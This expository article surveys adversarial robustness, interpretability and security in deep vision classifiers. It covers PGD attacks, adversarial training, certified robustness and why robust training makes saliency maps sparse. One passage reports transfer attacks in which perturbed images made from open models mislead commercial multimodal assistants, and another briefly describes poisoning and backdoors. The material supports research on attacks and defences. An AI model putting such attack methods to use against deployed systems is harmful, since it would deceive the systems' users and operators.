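# Adversarial robustness, interpretability and security in deep vision models: how they are related

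## What robustness, interpretability and security mean for an image classifier

Adversarial robustness, interpretability and security are three properties of deep vision models, the neural networks that recognise objects in images. A robust model keeps giving the right answer when someone slightly changes its input to fool it. An interpretable model works in a way that people can understand. A secure model withstands people who want to misuse it, copy it or extract data from it. Interest in how the three relate goes back to 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in deep networks, which are images that look unchanged to a person but that the network misclassifies. Such images are a security problem because an attacker can make them on purpose. They also puzzle people who want to understand the network, because they suggest that it relies on something other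 than what people see. Researchers disagree about how closely the three properties are connected.

### The classifier and its input gradient

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. Models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, which depend on millions of weights θ, and outputs one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

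After training the weights stay fixed, and one can study how the loss depends on the image. The input gradient g is the derivative of the loss, or of a single class score, with respect to each pixel value. It has the same shape as the image. For a small change δ to the image x, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, write it,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \langle g, \delta\rangle, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x).$$

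An attacker can use the gradient g to decide which way to change each pixel, and an analyst can display g as an image to see where the model is sensitive. This image is the simplest kind of saliency map. Much of the supposed link between robustness and interpretability starts from this shared use of g.

An attacker with no limits could replace the whole image, so the definition of an attack includes a perturbation budget ε, which limits the size of the change as measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so 4/255 is a change of four levels. Budgets in different norms are hard to compare. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, an attacker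 can change one colour value of one pixel from zero to its maximum, or spread a change of the same length over the image. A perturbation that changes every value of an ImageNet photograph by 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 6.

The first-order formula shows why small perturbations can do harm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the worst change moves every value by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose each of the 150,528 entries of g has size 0.001 and ε is 4/255. Changing one value by ε then moves the loss by less than 0.00002, but changing every value in its worst direction raises the loss by about 2.4, which cuts the probability of the correct class to less than a tenth of what it was. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the loss by 0.006.

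### Attacks, adversarial training and proofs

An adversarial example is an input changed within the budget so that the model misclassifies it although a person would still give the original label. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences for machine learning affect one another's risks, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

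where y is the correct label. For a deep network nobody can solve this exactly at reasonable cost, so attackers search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, give for an ℓ∞ budget in this form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x^t))\big).$$

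The attacker starts at the original image or a slightly noisy copy, computes the input gradient, and moves every pixel value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, to within those limits. The attacker repeats this tens of times, recomputing the gradient at every step because the first-order formula holds only near the current image.

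Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. The training algorithm looks for the weights that minimise the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of methods for testing robustness, credits this min-max form to Aleksander Madry and colleagues. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four ImageNet models that were all trained with three PGD steps per image. With three steps, each weight update takes roughly four passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

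Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Any measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might find errors that the first one missed. Researchers therefore prefer AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the field's public leaderboard, describes it as an ensemble of attacks, some with access to the model's internals and some without. A ResNet-101 from Reznik and colleagues keeps 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but only 42.2% under AutoAttack.

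A weak test can be far more misleading. Fox and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about pictures, with budgets up to 255/255, at which the attacker can turn the picture into any other. The model still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly, down from 87.4%. Either the search was far from the worst case or many of the questions can be answered without the picture, and in both cases the figure is a poor measure of robustness.

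Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) derives this guarantee from the Lipschitz constant K, a bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If a two-class classifier decides by the sign of f(x), a perturbation of ℓ2 length r changes f by at most K·r, so the sign cannot flip when r is smaller than |f(x)|/K. This value is the guaranteed radius. With more classes, it is the smallest of the radii calculated for the predicted class against each other class. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a bound on K for the whole network, but the product is often so large that the guaranteed radius is close to zero. *LipNeXt* avoids this by building the network from operations that never increase the distance between their inputs, which keeps K at 1.

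Randomised smoothing, the main alternative, adds random noise to many copies of the image, averages the predictions, and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists another family, relaxation methods, which replace the network's nonlinear steps with simpler bounds.

### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

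*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026, the newest of which date from 2024. The table gives the most robust model in each of the four tracks, followed by the highest certified figures that Hu and colleagues report at the radii shown.

| Data set and budget | Kind of figure | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
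| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | measured | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | measured | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | measured | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | measured | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | certified | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | certified | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | certified | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best ordinary models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, so robust models are still less accurate. On ImageNet they trail ordinary models of the same architecture by 8.5 points on average, by Bunzel's count. Large commercial models that take both images and text are also easy to mislead. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared images using openly available models, without querying their targets or having access to their internals. They then showed the images to ten commercial models, including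 GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. When the changes to an image were limited to 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the models described something close to the attacker's chosen scene for 77.1% of the images. With a limit of 8/255 the rate was 47.7%, averaged over six of the models.

### Four meanings of interpretability

Calling a vision model interpretable can mean four things. The first is that its saliency maps look sensible, for example by highlighting pixels on the bird and not on the sky. Researchers call input gradients perceptually aligned when they look to people like parts of the object. The second is that the maps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes, whether or not they look sensible. A common test hides the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. The third is that the maps are stable, meaning that two nearly identical images give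 nearly identical maps. The fourth is that single units in the network, or directions in a layer, stand for concepts that people recognise, such as wheels or fur.

These four properties can occur separately, even in simple cases. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so its input gradient is the list of weights, the same for every image. The gradient map is therefore perfectly stable and an exact account of the computation, but it may look like static, and the classifier has no internal units to name. A program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using the classifier produces maps that look sensible and hardly change between similar images, but they explain nothing about the classifier. An experiment that tests one of the four properties therefore doesn't establish the other three.

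Besides saliency maps, Duddu and colleagues list as explanations the training records that most influenced a prediction and the smallest change to an input that would have produced a more favourable outcome. The latter, called a counterfactual explanation, is mathematically very close to an adversarial example. They differ in whether a person sees the change as meaningful.

Wang and colleagues reduced each image and its input gradient to outline maps, scored how well the two matched, and ranked 38 models by that score. Across eight test conditions, this ranking agreed with the ranking from actual attacks on 83.7% of model pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the positions of the gradient values substantially reduced the agreement, so it depends largely on their spatial arrangement. This is good evidence that more robust models tend to have gradients that follow the structure of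 the image. It concerns interpretability in the first sense, or something near it, and does not test faithfulness. Wang and colleagues describe a general theory of the connection as an open problem.

Robust models do not necessarily see as people do, though all four kinds of interpretability would be easier to get if they did. To test the resemblance, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust models confidently put in different classes, repeating this for each pair of their four models. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, for 1,008 pictures in all. Each model matched the human choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

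The models' average agreement with people had to be near 50%, because the two models in each pair disagree on every picture by design and each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. The experiment does show that people largely agreed with one another about these pictures and that none of the four models stood out as closer to them. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so robust training has not given these models human categories.

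### Security by asset and threat model

Security means protecting something of value from someone who might harm it. A company that offers an image classifier to the public has at least three assets to protect: the correctness of the predictions, the secrecy of the model, and the privacy of the people whose data was used for training. Adversarial examples and poisoning both threaten correctness. In poisoning, the attacker adds harmful records to the training data, sometimes to plant a backdoor that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger appears. Model extraction, in which the attacker builds a copy of the model from its answers to queries, threatens secrecy. Membership inference, in which the attacker determines whether a given record was in the training data, threatens privacy. This can be a serious threat if the training set consists of, for example, patients with one disease.

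A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Fox and colleagues test against an attacker who wants any wrong answer, knows the model's weights and gradients, and can change the image within an ℓ∞ budget but not the question. Nie and colleagues assume an attacker who wants a particular wrong description and knows nothing about the target's internals. A defence can work against one of these attackers and fail against the other, so a claim that a model is secure means little without a stated threat model.

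Robustness to small perturbations, then, answers one kind of attack on one asset. Even for correct predictions it leaves a good deal open:

- The attacker may use a different kind of change. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attack types and 20 strengths in which accuracy under the worst case across attacks fell below random guessing.
- The attacker may not care whether the change is visible. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on altered images with no limit on the size of the change, including pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. Six people kept more than 93% accuracy on such overlaid pictures at every strength, while most of the models that took the same test got much worse. Training on one set of patterns helped a model with new shapes but not with new colours.
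- The attacker may act before training ends, by poisoning, when there is no test image to perturb.

A perturbation budget does not directly apply to the other two assets. Someone can still try to copy a model with perfect robust accuracy by querying it, and the model may still behave differently on the records it trained on. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) gives a sense of how much of security lies outside adversarial examples. The survey sorts attacks into four classes, by whether they start from data or from the model and which of the two they harm. It includes attacks in all four while deliberately giving little space to classical adversarial examples, which earlier surveys already cover.

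### Three positions on how they relate

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, calls the studies of interpretability and adversaries "inseparable" and gives four links between them. Methods that make networks more robust tend to make them more interpretable, and vice versa. Interpretability tools can and should guide the design of attacks, since a tool that helps someone break a network has revealed something true about it. Adversarial examples can also serve as interpretability tools. Looking for harmful mechanisms inside a network and looking for inputs that trigger them are similar ways of catching a model whose bad behaviour rarely shows in training.

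Only the first of these links is about the properties of models. The others are about methods of studying them, and could hold even if robustness and interpretability varied independently. Casper's argument also does not extend to copying models or to the privacy of training data. The inseparability position is best supported if robust training improves interpretability in several of the four senses and training for clearer explanations makes a model harder to fool with strong attacks. A robust model that nobody can interpret, or an interpretable model that is easy to fool, would be evidence against it.

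On another view, the properties are distinct but have some causes in common, and this produces partial links. Duddu and colleagues come near to this position. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie many of the side effects that a defence against one risk has on other risks. Overfitting is the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns a single training record, and they define it as the difference that the record's presence makes:

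$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P\big[f(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in training data}\big] - P\big[f(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}\big].$$

A value near one means that the model classifies the record correctly only because it was trained on that record. Researchers have proposed other common causes for the link between robustness and interpretability, including superposition (the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions) and non-robust features (patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse). A shared cause can be tested by strengthening or removing it while holding everything else fixed. Both properties should then change, and the link should disappear where the cause is absent. Duddu and colleagues used their framework to predict two interactions that nobody had examined and confirmed both by experiment, which supports explaining such links by shared causes.

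The third position, common in security research, is that robustness, secrecy, privacy and explanation are separate goals, each with its own attacks and defences, and that the defences happen to interact. The standard example, which Duddu and colleagues also cite, is adversarial training, which protects predictions but makes membership inference easier. Wang and Luan collect cases in which one attack helps or hinders another. Poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, whereas planting a backdoor can make later extraction less effective. The third position is more plausible if whether these interactions help or harm keeps changing with the defence, the data set and the threat model, so that no common cause predicts the effect and engineers have to measure each interaction separately.

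Wang and colleagues found a correlation between gradient structure and robustness across existing models. Such a correlation fits the view that the properties are inseparable about as well as the view that they have shared causes. Robust models usually differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once, including architecture, training data and length of training. To tell these views apart, an experimenter has to change one property and measure the effect on the others.

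## Why adversarial training makes saliency maps sparse

Researchers can test how adversarial training affects saliency maps by training the same network with and without it and comparing the maps. With ordinary training, an image network's input gradient usually looks like static spread over the whole picture. After adversarial training, the gradient is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are close to zero and a small share of the pixels accounts for most of its total size.

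Adversarial training can make saliency maps sparse even though its objective contains no term for explanations. The damage an attacker can do depends on the input gradient, so training that limits the damage also changes the gradient. Whether the gradient becomes sparse or only smaller depends on the norm that limits the attack.

### The cost of a weight under attack

Take a linear score w·x + b, whose input gradient is w, and suppose that it should be positive for the image x. An ℓ∞ attacker who wants the score as low as possible proceeds as in the first-order formula for the loss, but with the signs reversed. Every pixel moves by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which costs the score ε|w_i| per pixel:

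$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta)+b \;=\; w\cdot x+b-\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;=\; w\cdot x+b-\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the attacker's best choice is to perturb in the direction of −w, which lowers the score by ε times the ℓ2 norm of w. In general, the score falls by ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations δ of size 1 in the norm that the budget limits. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

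Suppose an image has 100 pixels and an attacker can change each one by up to ε = 0.03. The attacker can lower the score of a linear classifier with a weight of 0.1 on every pixel by 100 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.3, but can lower the score of a classifier with a single weight of 1 by only 0.03. An ℓ2 attacker can lower both scores by the same amount, because both sets of weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1. That amount is 0.3 if the ℓ2 budget is 0.3, which is the length of a perturbation that changes all 100 pixels by 0.03.

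Training against the ℓ∞ attacker therefore penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and ℓ1 penalties tend to produce zeros. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as reducing another from 1 to 0.99. Under a penalty on squared weights, the first reduction would lower the penalty by 0.0001 and the second by about 0.02, so removing a weight that is already small would make little difference.

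Spread-out weights also have the advantage of collecting evidence from more pixels, but a pixel helps under attack only if it predicts the label well enough. Suppose the pixel values are centred so that pixel i averages a_i in one class and −a_i in the other, and call a_i the pixel's strength. A positive weight w_i then adds w_i a_i to the average score on the correct side, and the attacker subtracts w_i ε. If ε is 0.03, a pixel of strength 0.5 keeps nearly all its contribution. In ordinary training, 99 pixels of strength 0.02, each with weight 0.1, add 0.198 to the average score. The attacker can subtract 0.297, so under attack these pixels lower the score overall. If every pixel had the same strength and it exceeded ε, the attack would give no reason to drop any of them. Sparsity in this model comes from having many weakly predictive pixels alongside a few strong ones.

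### Earlier results for linear models

The ℓ1 term is nearly as old as the study of adversarial examples in deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. With labels y of +1 or −1, the worst-case loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big).$$

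In adversarial training, the penalty is inside the loss, which is nearly flat once the model classifies an image correctly by a wide margin. The penalty can therefore fade as the model becomes confident, whereas a standard ℓ1 penalty is added outside the loss and never fades. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with an attack budget of 0.25. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and left the network with more than 5% error on its training data.

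Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, found the same dual-norm term when a linear model predicts a quantity instead of a class. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, ℓ∞ training gave sparse solutions almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso, the standard method with an ℓ1 penalty. Training against ℓ2 attacks resembled ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but rarely makes them zero. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) proves that ℓ∞ training can recover which parameters are truly zero, but only if the attack budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

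Another linear argument concerns the resemblance between map and image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, defined the alignment of a saliency map with its image as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

For a linear classifier without a bias term b, this alignment equals the Euclidean distance from the image to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction. For an image of given length, the distance is largest when the weights w are a scaled copy of the image. With a bias, distance and alignment can differ by up to |b|/‖w‖. Etmann and colleagues proved a similar bound for networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. The error term in their bound comes from the biases of all layers and can be large.

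To test this idea, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient and varied its strength. On both MNIST and ImageNet, models with higher median robustness had higher median alignment, although the rise levelled off on MNIST. Within a single MNIST model, images farther from the decision boundary also had better aligned maps. On ImageNet, there was no visible correlation between robustness and alignment across individual images, which they attribute to the networks being much less linear. The linear argument accounts for the trend across models but does not predict which ImageNet photographs will have a clear map. It also doesn't explain sparsity, since a map identical to the photograph would have just as few zeros.

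In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved a formal version of the comparison between a pixel's strength and the budget ε. For a group of features that are independent of the rest once the label is known, an average training step changes the size of the weights by at most a positive factor times (a − ε), where a is the group's weighted average strength. Weights on features weaker than ε therefore shrink towards zero, and they shrink faster the larger the gap.

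They then linked weights to Integrated Gradients, a saliency method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the input image. The method then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's change from the baseline. In a one-layer model, this gives each pixel a score proportional to its weight times its change, so a pixel with zero weight scores zero. For the same models, they proved that ℓ∞ adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty on unstable explanations.

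Their experiments also covered models with more than one layer. They compared adversarial training with ordinary training plus an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, and measured sparsity with the Gini index. This index is 0 when all entries are equally large and close to 1 when only one entry is nonzero. They used convolutional networks for the first three data sets in the table, which contain images, and logistic regression for the last two, which contain tabular data on mushroom traits and e-mail statistics. All gains are for Integrated Gradients, relative to ordinary training.

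| Data set | Gini gain, adversarial training | Gini gain, ℓ1 weight penalty | Accuracy lost, adversarial training | Accuracy lost, ℓ1 weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

In logistic regression, adversarial training and the weight penalty are almost equally effective at making saliency maps sparse, as the linear theory predicts. The weight penalty is much less effective in the image networks, so sparse weights alone do not explain sparse maps in deep networks.

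### From weights to gradients

The gradient of a deep network results from multiplying the weights of many layers, and it changes from image to image. Close to any one image, however, the first-order formula holds, with the gradient in place of w. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that a small attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. For small ℓ∞ budgets, adversarial training therefore comes close to minimising

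$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\big\|_1\Big].$$

This penalty applies to the gradient, not the weights, so a network can have dense weights in every layer and still incur a small penalty if they combine into few large derivatives. That would explain why penalising the weights had so little effect on the image networks in the table. With two classes and a single score, the gradient of the loss is a multiple of the gradient of the score, so both are zero in the same places.

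If the argument is right, we should be able to choose the structure of the map by changing the attack. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) works this out for several attacks. When the Euclidean length of the change is limited within each patch of the image, training penalises the sum of the patches' gradient lengths, so it favours maps where a few whole patches stand out rather than scattered pixels. An attack that is penalised more for changing some regions than others can draw the map towards places where human experts look.

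The penalty can also work without any attack during training. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a direct penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient tended to withstand one-step ℓ∞ attacks better than those trained with an ℓ2 penalty.

The first-order argument is an approximation that holds only for small perturbation budgets. It also doesn't guarantee sparsity, because a network can lower the ℓ1 norm of its gradient in other ways, such as halving every entry.

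### The limit theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, went beyond linear models with a theorem about networks that have one hidden layer of ReLU units. They begin by rewriting adversarial training as ordinary training plus a penalty. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, the output f(x) lies between them, and the loss is the absolute difference |f(x) − y|. For an image with label 1, the attacker looks for the lowest output within the budget, and the worst-case loss splits into two parts:

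$$1-\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta)=\underbrace{1-f(x)}_{\text{ordinary loss}}+\underbrace{f(x)-\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta)}_{\text{damage by the attacker}}.$$

The loss on an image with label 0 splits in the same way, with the highest output instead of the lowest. The average damage divided by ε is called a nonlocal total variation. Total variation measures how much a function rises and falls, and the nonlocal version compares each image with the whole region the attacker can reach. So adversarial training with this loss minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the nonlocal total variation. Unlike the first-order formula, this formula is exact for any budget.

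The second step is to shrink the budget ε to zero. The damage divided by ε then tends to the dual norm of the gradient of f at the image, which is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attacker, so the penalty becomes the average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data.

The third step concerns the networks themselves. Lunk and colleagues add weight decay, which penalises squared weights with a strength λ. Without it, the weights could grow without bound and the sequence of trained networks might not converge. Because many different sets of weights can represent the same function, Lunk and colleagues measure a function's complexity by the smallest weight-decay penalty of any infinitely wide network that represents it. This quantity is the Barron semi-norm, written [f] below.

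Finally, the number of training examples n and the number of hidden units m go to infinity while ε and λ go to zero. The budget must not shrink too fast: both log^{3/2}(n)/(ε√n) and 1/(ε√m) have to vanish, and the ratio λ/ε has to approach a positive constant α. Setting m = n and ε = λ = n^{−1/3} satisfies these conditions. The theorem then states that, with probability one, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function that minimises

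$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1+\alpha\,[f]$$

among all functions with the lowest possible expected loss. Because both penalties vanish, accuracy comes first, and any function with avoidable errors eventually drops out. The penalties decide between the functions that remain. If f is linear, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which favours sparse weights. Otherwise it favours functions that are flat around most images and have few large derivatives near the decision boundary.

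This choice between functions matters only if several of them tie for the lowest expected loss. The theorem also allows cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic training loss. But cross-entropy is strictly convex in the score, so under the theorem's assumptions at most one function can reach the minimum, and there is no tie for the penalties to break. For networks trained with cross-entropy, sparsity must therefore be explained by what happens at budgets of ordinary size, where the gradient penalty competes directly with accuracy.

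Lunk and colleagues illustrate the effect at such a budget with points in a plane. In a central square both labels are equally likely, so the data do not determine where the boundary should run. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary that followed individual training points. Adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks produced a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has a single non-zero entry. With ℓ2 attacks, the boundary ran roughly diagonally. This difference fits the theory, because a right-angled path between opposite corners of a square is as long as the diagonal in the ℓ1 norm but longer in the ℓ2 norm.

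### Tests on image networks

To find out whether a gradient has become sparser or only smaller, one needs a measure that ignores its overall size. Lunk and colleagues use Hoyer sparsity, which for a gradient g with d entries is

$$H(g)=\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

In the 100-pixel example, equal weights of 0.1 give (10 − 10)/9 = 0 and the single weight of 1 gives (10 − 1)/9 = 1. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change these values.

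The experiment closest to the theorem used two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units, trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It rose to 0.20 with adversarial training and to 0.22 with the total-variation penalty. These values are modest, since a long list of random numbers from a normal distribution also scores about 0.20.

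The tests on deeper networks covered a wider range of budgets. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds for each budget, and took ResNet50 networks for ImageNet from a public collection. They measured robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. In both cases, adversarial training lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and increased the share of entries below fixed thresholds. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the training budget, so the gradients did not merely shrink. Even small budgets made the gradients sparser, and at those budgets the models were about as accurate on unchanged images as ordinary ones. The results barely differed between seeds.

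Two further experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 provide the best evidence that the norm of the attack matters. In one, Lunk and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay in ordinary training, which brought no robustness and had very little effect on Hoyer sparsity. In the other, they trained against ℓ2 attacks. Robust accuracy and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient both changed, but Hoyer sparsity did not change significantly and even fell somewhat as the attack budget grew. A model can therefore become more robust without its maps becoming sparser, which is evidence against sparse maps being a general sign of robustness.

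The increase is not always large, even with ℓ∞ attacks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured the Gini index of plain gradient maps before and after adversarial training. The index rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, where the budget was 0.1, or about 25/255. On ImageNette, which consists of ten easy ImageNet classes, the budget was only 1/255 and the index rose from 0.51 to 0.53. The first-order formula predicts a weaker effect at a smaller budget, but the networks and images also differed.

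### Limits of the theorem

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and two classes. No comparable mathematical setting exists for deep feedforward networks in general. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to deep residual networks, such as ResNet18 and ResNet50, but they have not proved it, so the evidence about deep networks is only experimental so far.

The exact split into ordinary loss and total variation holds for special losses such as the absolute difference. With cross-entropy, the theorem's objective is related to, but not identical to, the usual min-max training described by Madry and colleagues. The two gave similar accuracy and sparsity on the points in the plane and on CIFAR-10, so the same mechanism is plausibly at work in both.

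The theorem also assumes that the perturbation budget shrinks to zero, but in practice it stays fixed at a value such as 4/255. The theorem requires networks that minimise the objective almost exactly, which nobody can check for a large model. It also requires weight decay to shrink along with the budget, but in the ResNet18 experiments weight decay stayed constant as the budget changed.

The theorem covers only the plain gradient, not Integrated Gradients or maps that average the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. There is experimental evidence for Integrated Gradients, at least. Chalasani and colleagues measured gains in sparsity, and Bhusal and colleagues found that its Gini index on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.61 to 0.71 with adversarial training.

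### Why sparse does not yet mean understandable

Chalasani and colleagues motivate sparsity with the example of a loan application. If a model bases its decision on three of the fifty entries in a form, a short list of those entries is a useful explanation because each entry means something by itself. A single pixel usually doesn't. In the 100-pixel example, the sparsest classifier relies on one pixel, so its map is a single dot. The dot fully describes the classifier, but a viewer can't tell from it what is in the picture. A sparse map may also be unfaithful to a deep network's computation, or unstable when the image changes slightly.

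The maps are also not strictly sparse. When Lunk and colleagues plotted the gradient values of an adversarially trained ResNet50, most were extremely small, but very few were exactly zero. The appearance of a map therefore depends partly on how the software scales the values for display.

Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision the gradient maps of three models for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. One model was trained normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an added layer that slightly blurs the network's internal feature maps. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision. The average ratings were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with blurring. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58%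 found the map from the model with blurring the most comprehensible, 27% chose adversarial training alone and 15% chose ordinary training.

Adversarial training clearly helped, but only to the middle of the scale. The further gain from blurring cannot be due to sparsity, because the blurred networks had a Gini index 0.01 lower than the other adversarially trained networks on both data sets. The students' comments suggest that the plain adversarial maps left out too much. Students often described them as "sharper but incomplete", and some wrote that they "miss structure around the object".

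## Gradients that resemble objects, and whether they bring robustness

After adversarial training, the pixels with large gradient values usually trace the edges and parts of the object in the picture. Sparsity alone does not explain these perceptually aligned gradients, so researchers have looked for another explanation. Some have also tested the reverse by training models to have such gradients and then attacking them to see whether they are harder to fool.

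### What the gradients of robust models look like

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared images of the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet that merges some classes into broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Their only changes to the gradients were to clip extreme values and rescale the rest for display. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people find relevant.

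They also ran PGD, which follows the gradient over many steps, with a much larger budget than the one used in training. Against an ordinary network, this produced a noisy copy of the original image, while against a robust network it produced an image that people could often take for a member of another class.

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used this effect to generate pictures with a single robust classifier and no separate image generator. They started from a blurry random image and repeatedly changed it to raise the score of the chosen class. With an ordinary network, this search needs extra penalties to keep the picture looking natural. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2019) changed images to activate single internal features of robust networks, which produced readable pictures of what each feature responds to.

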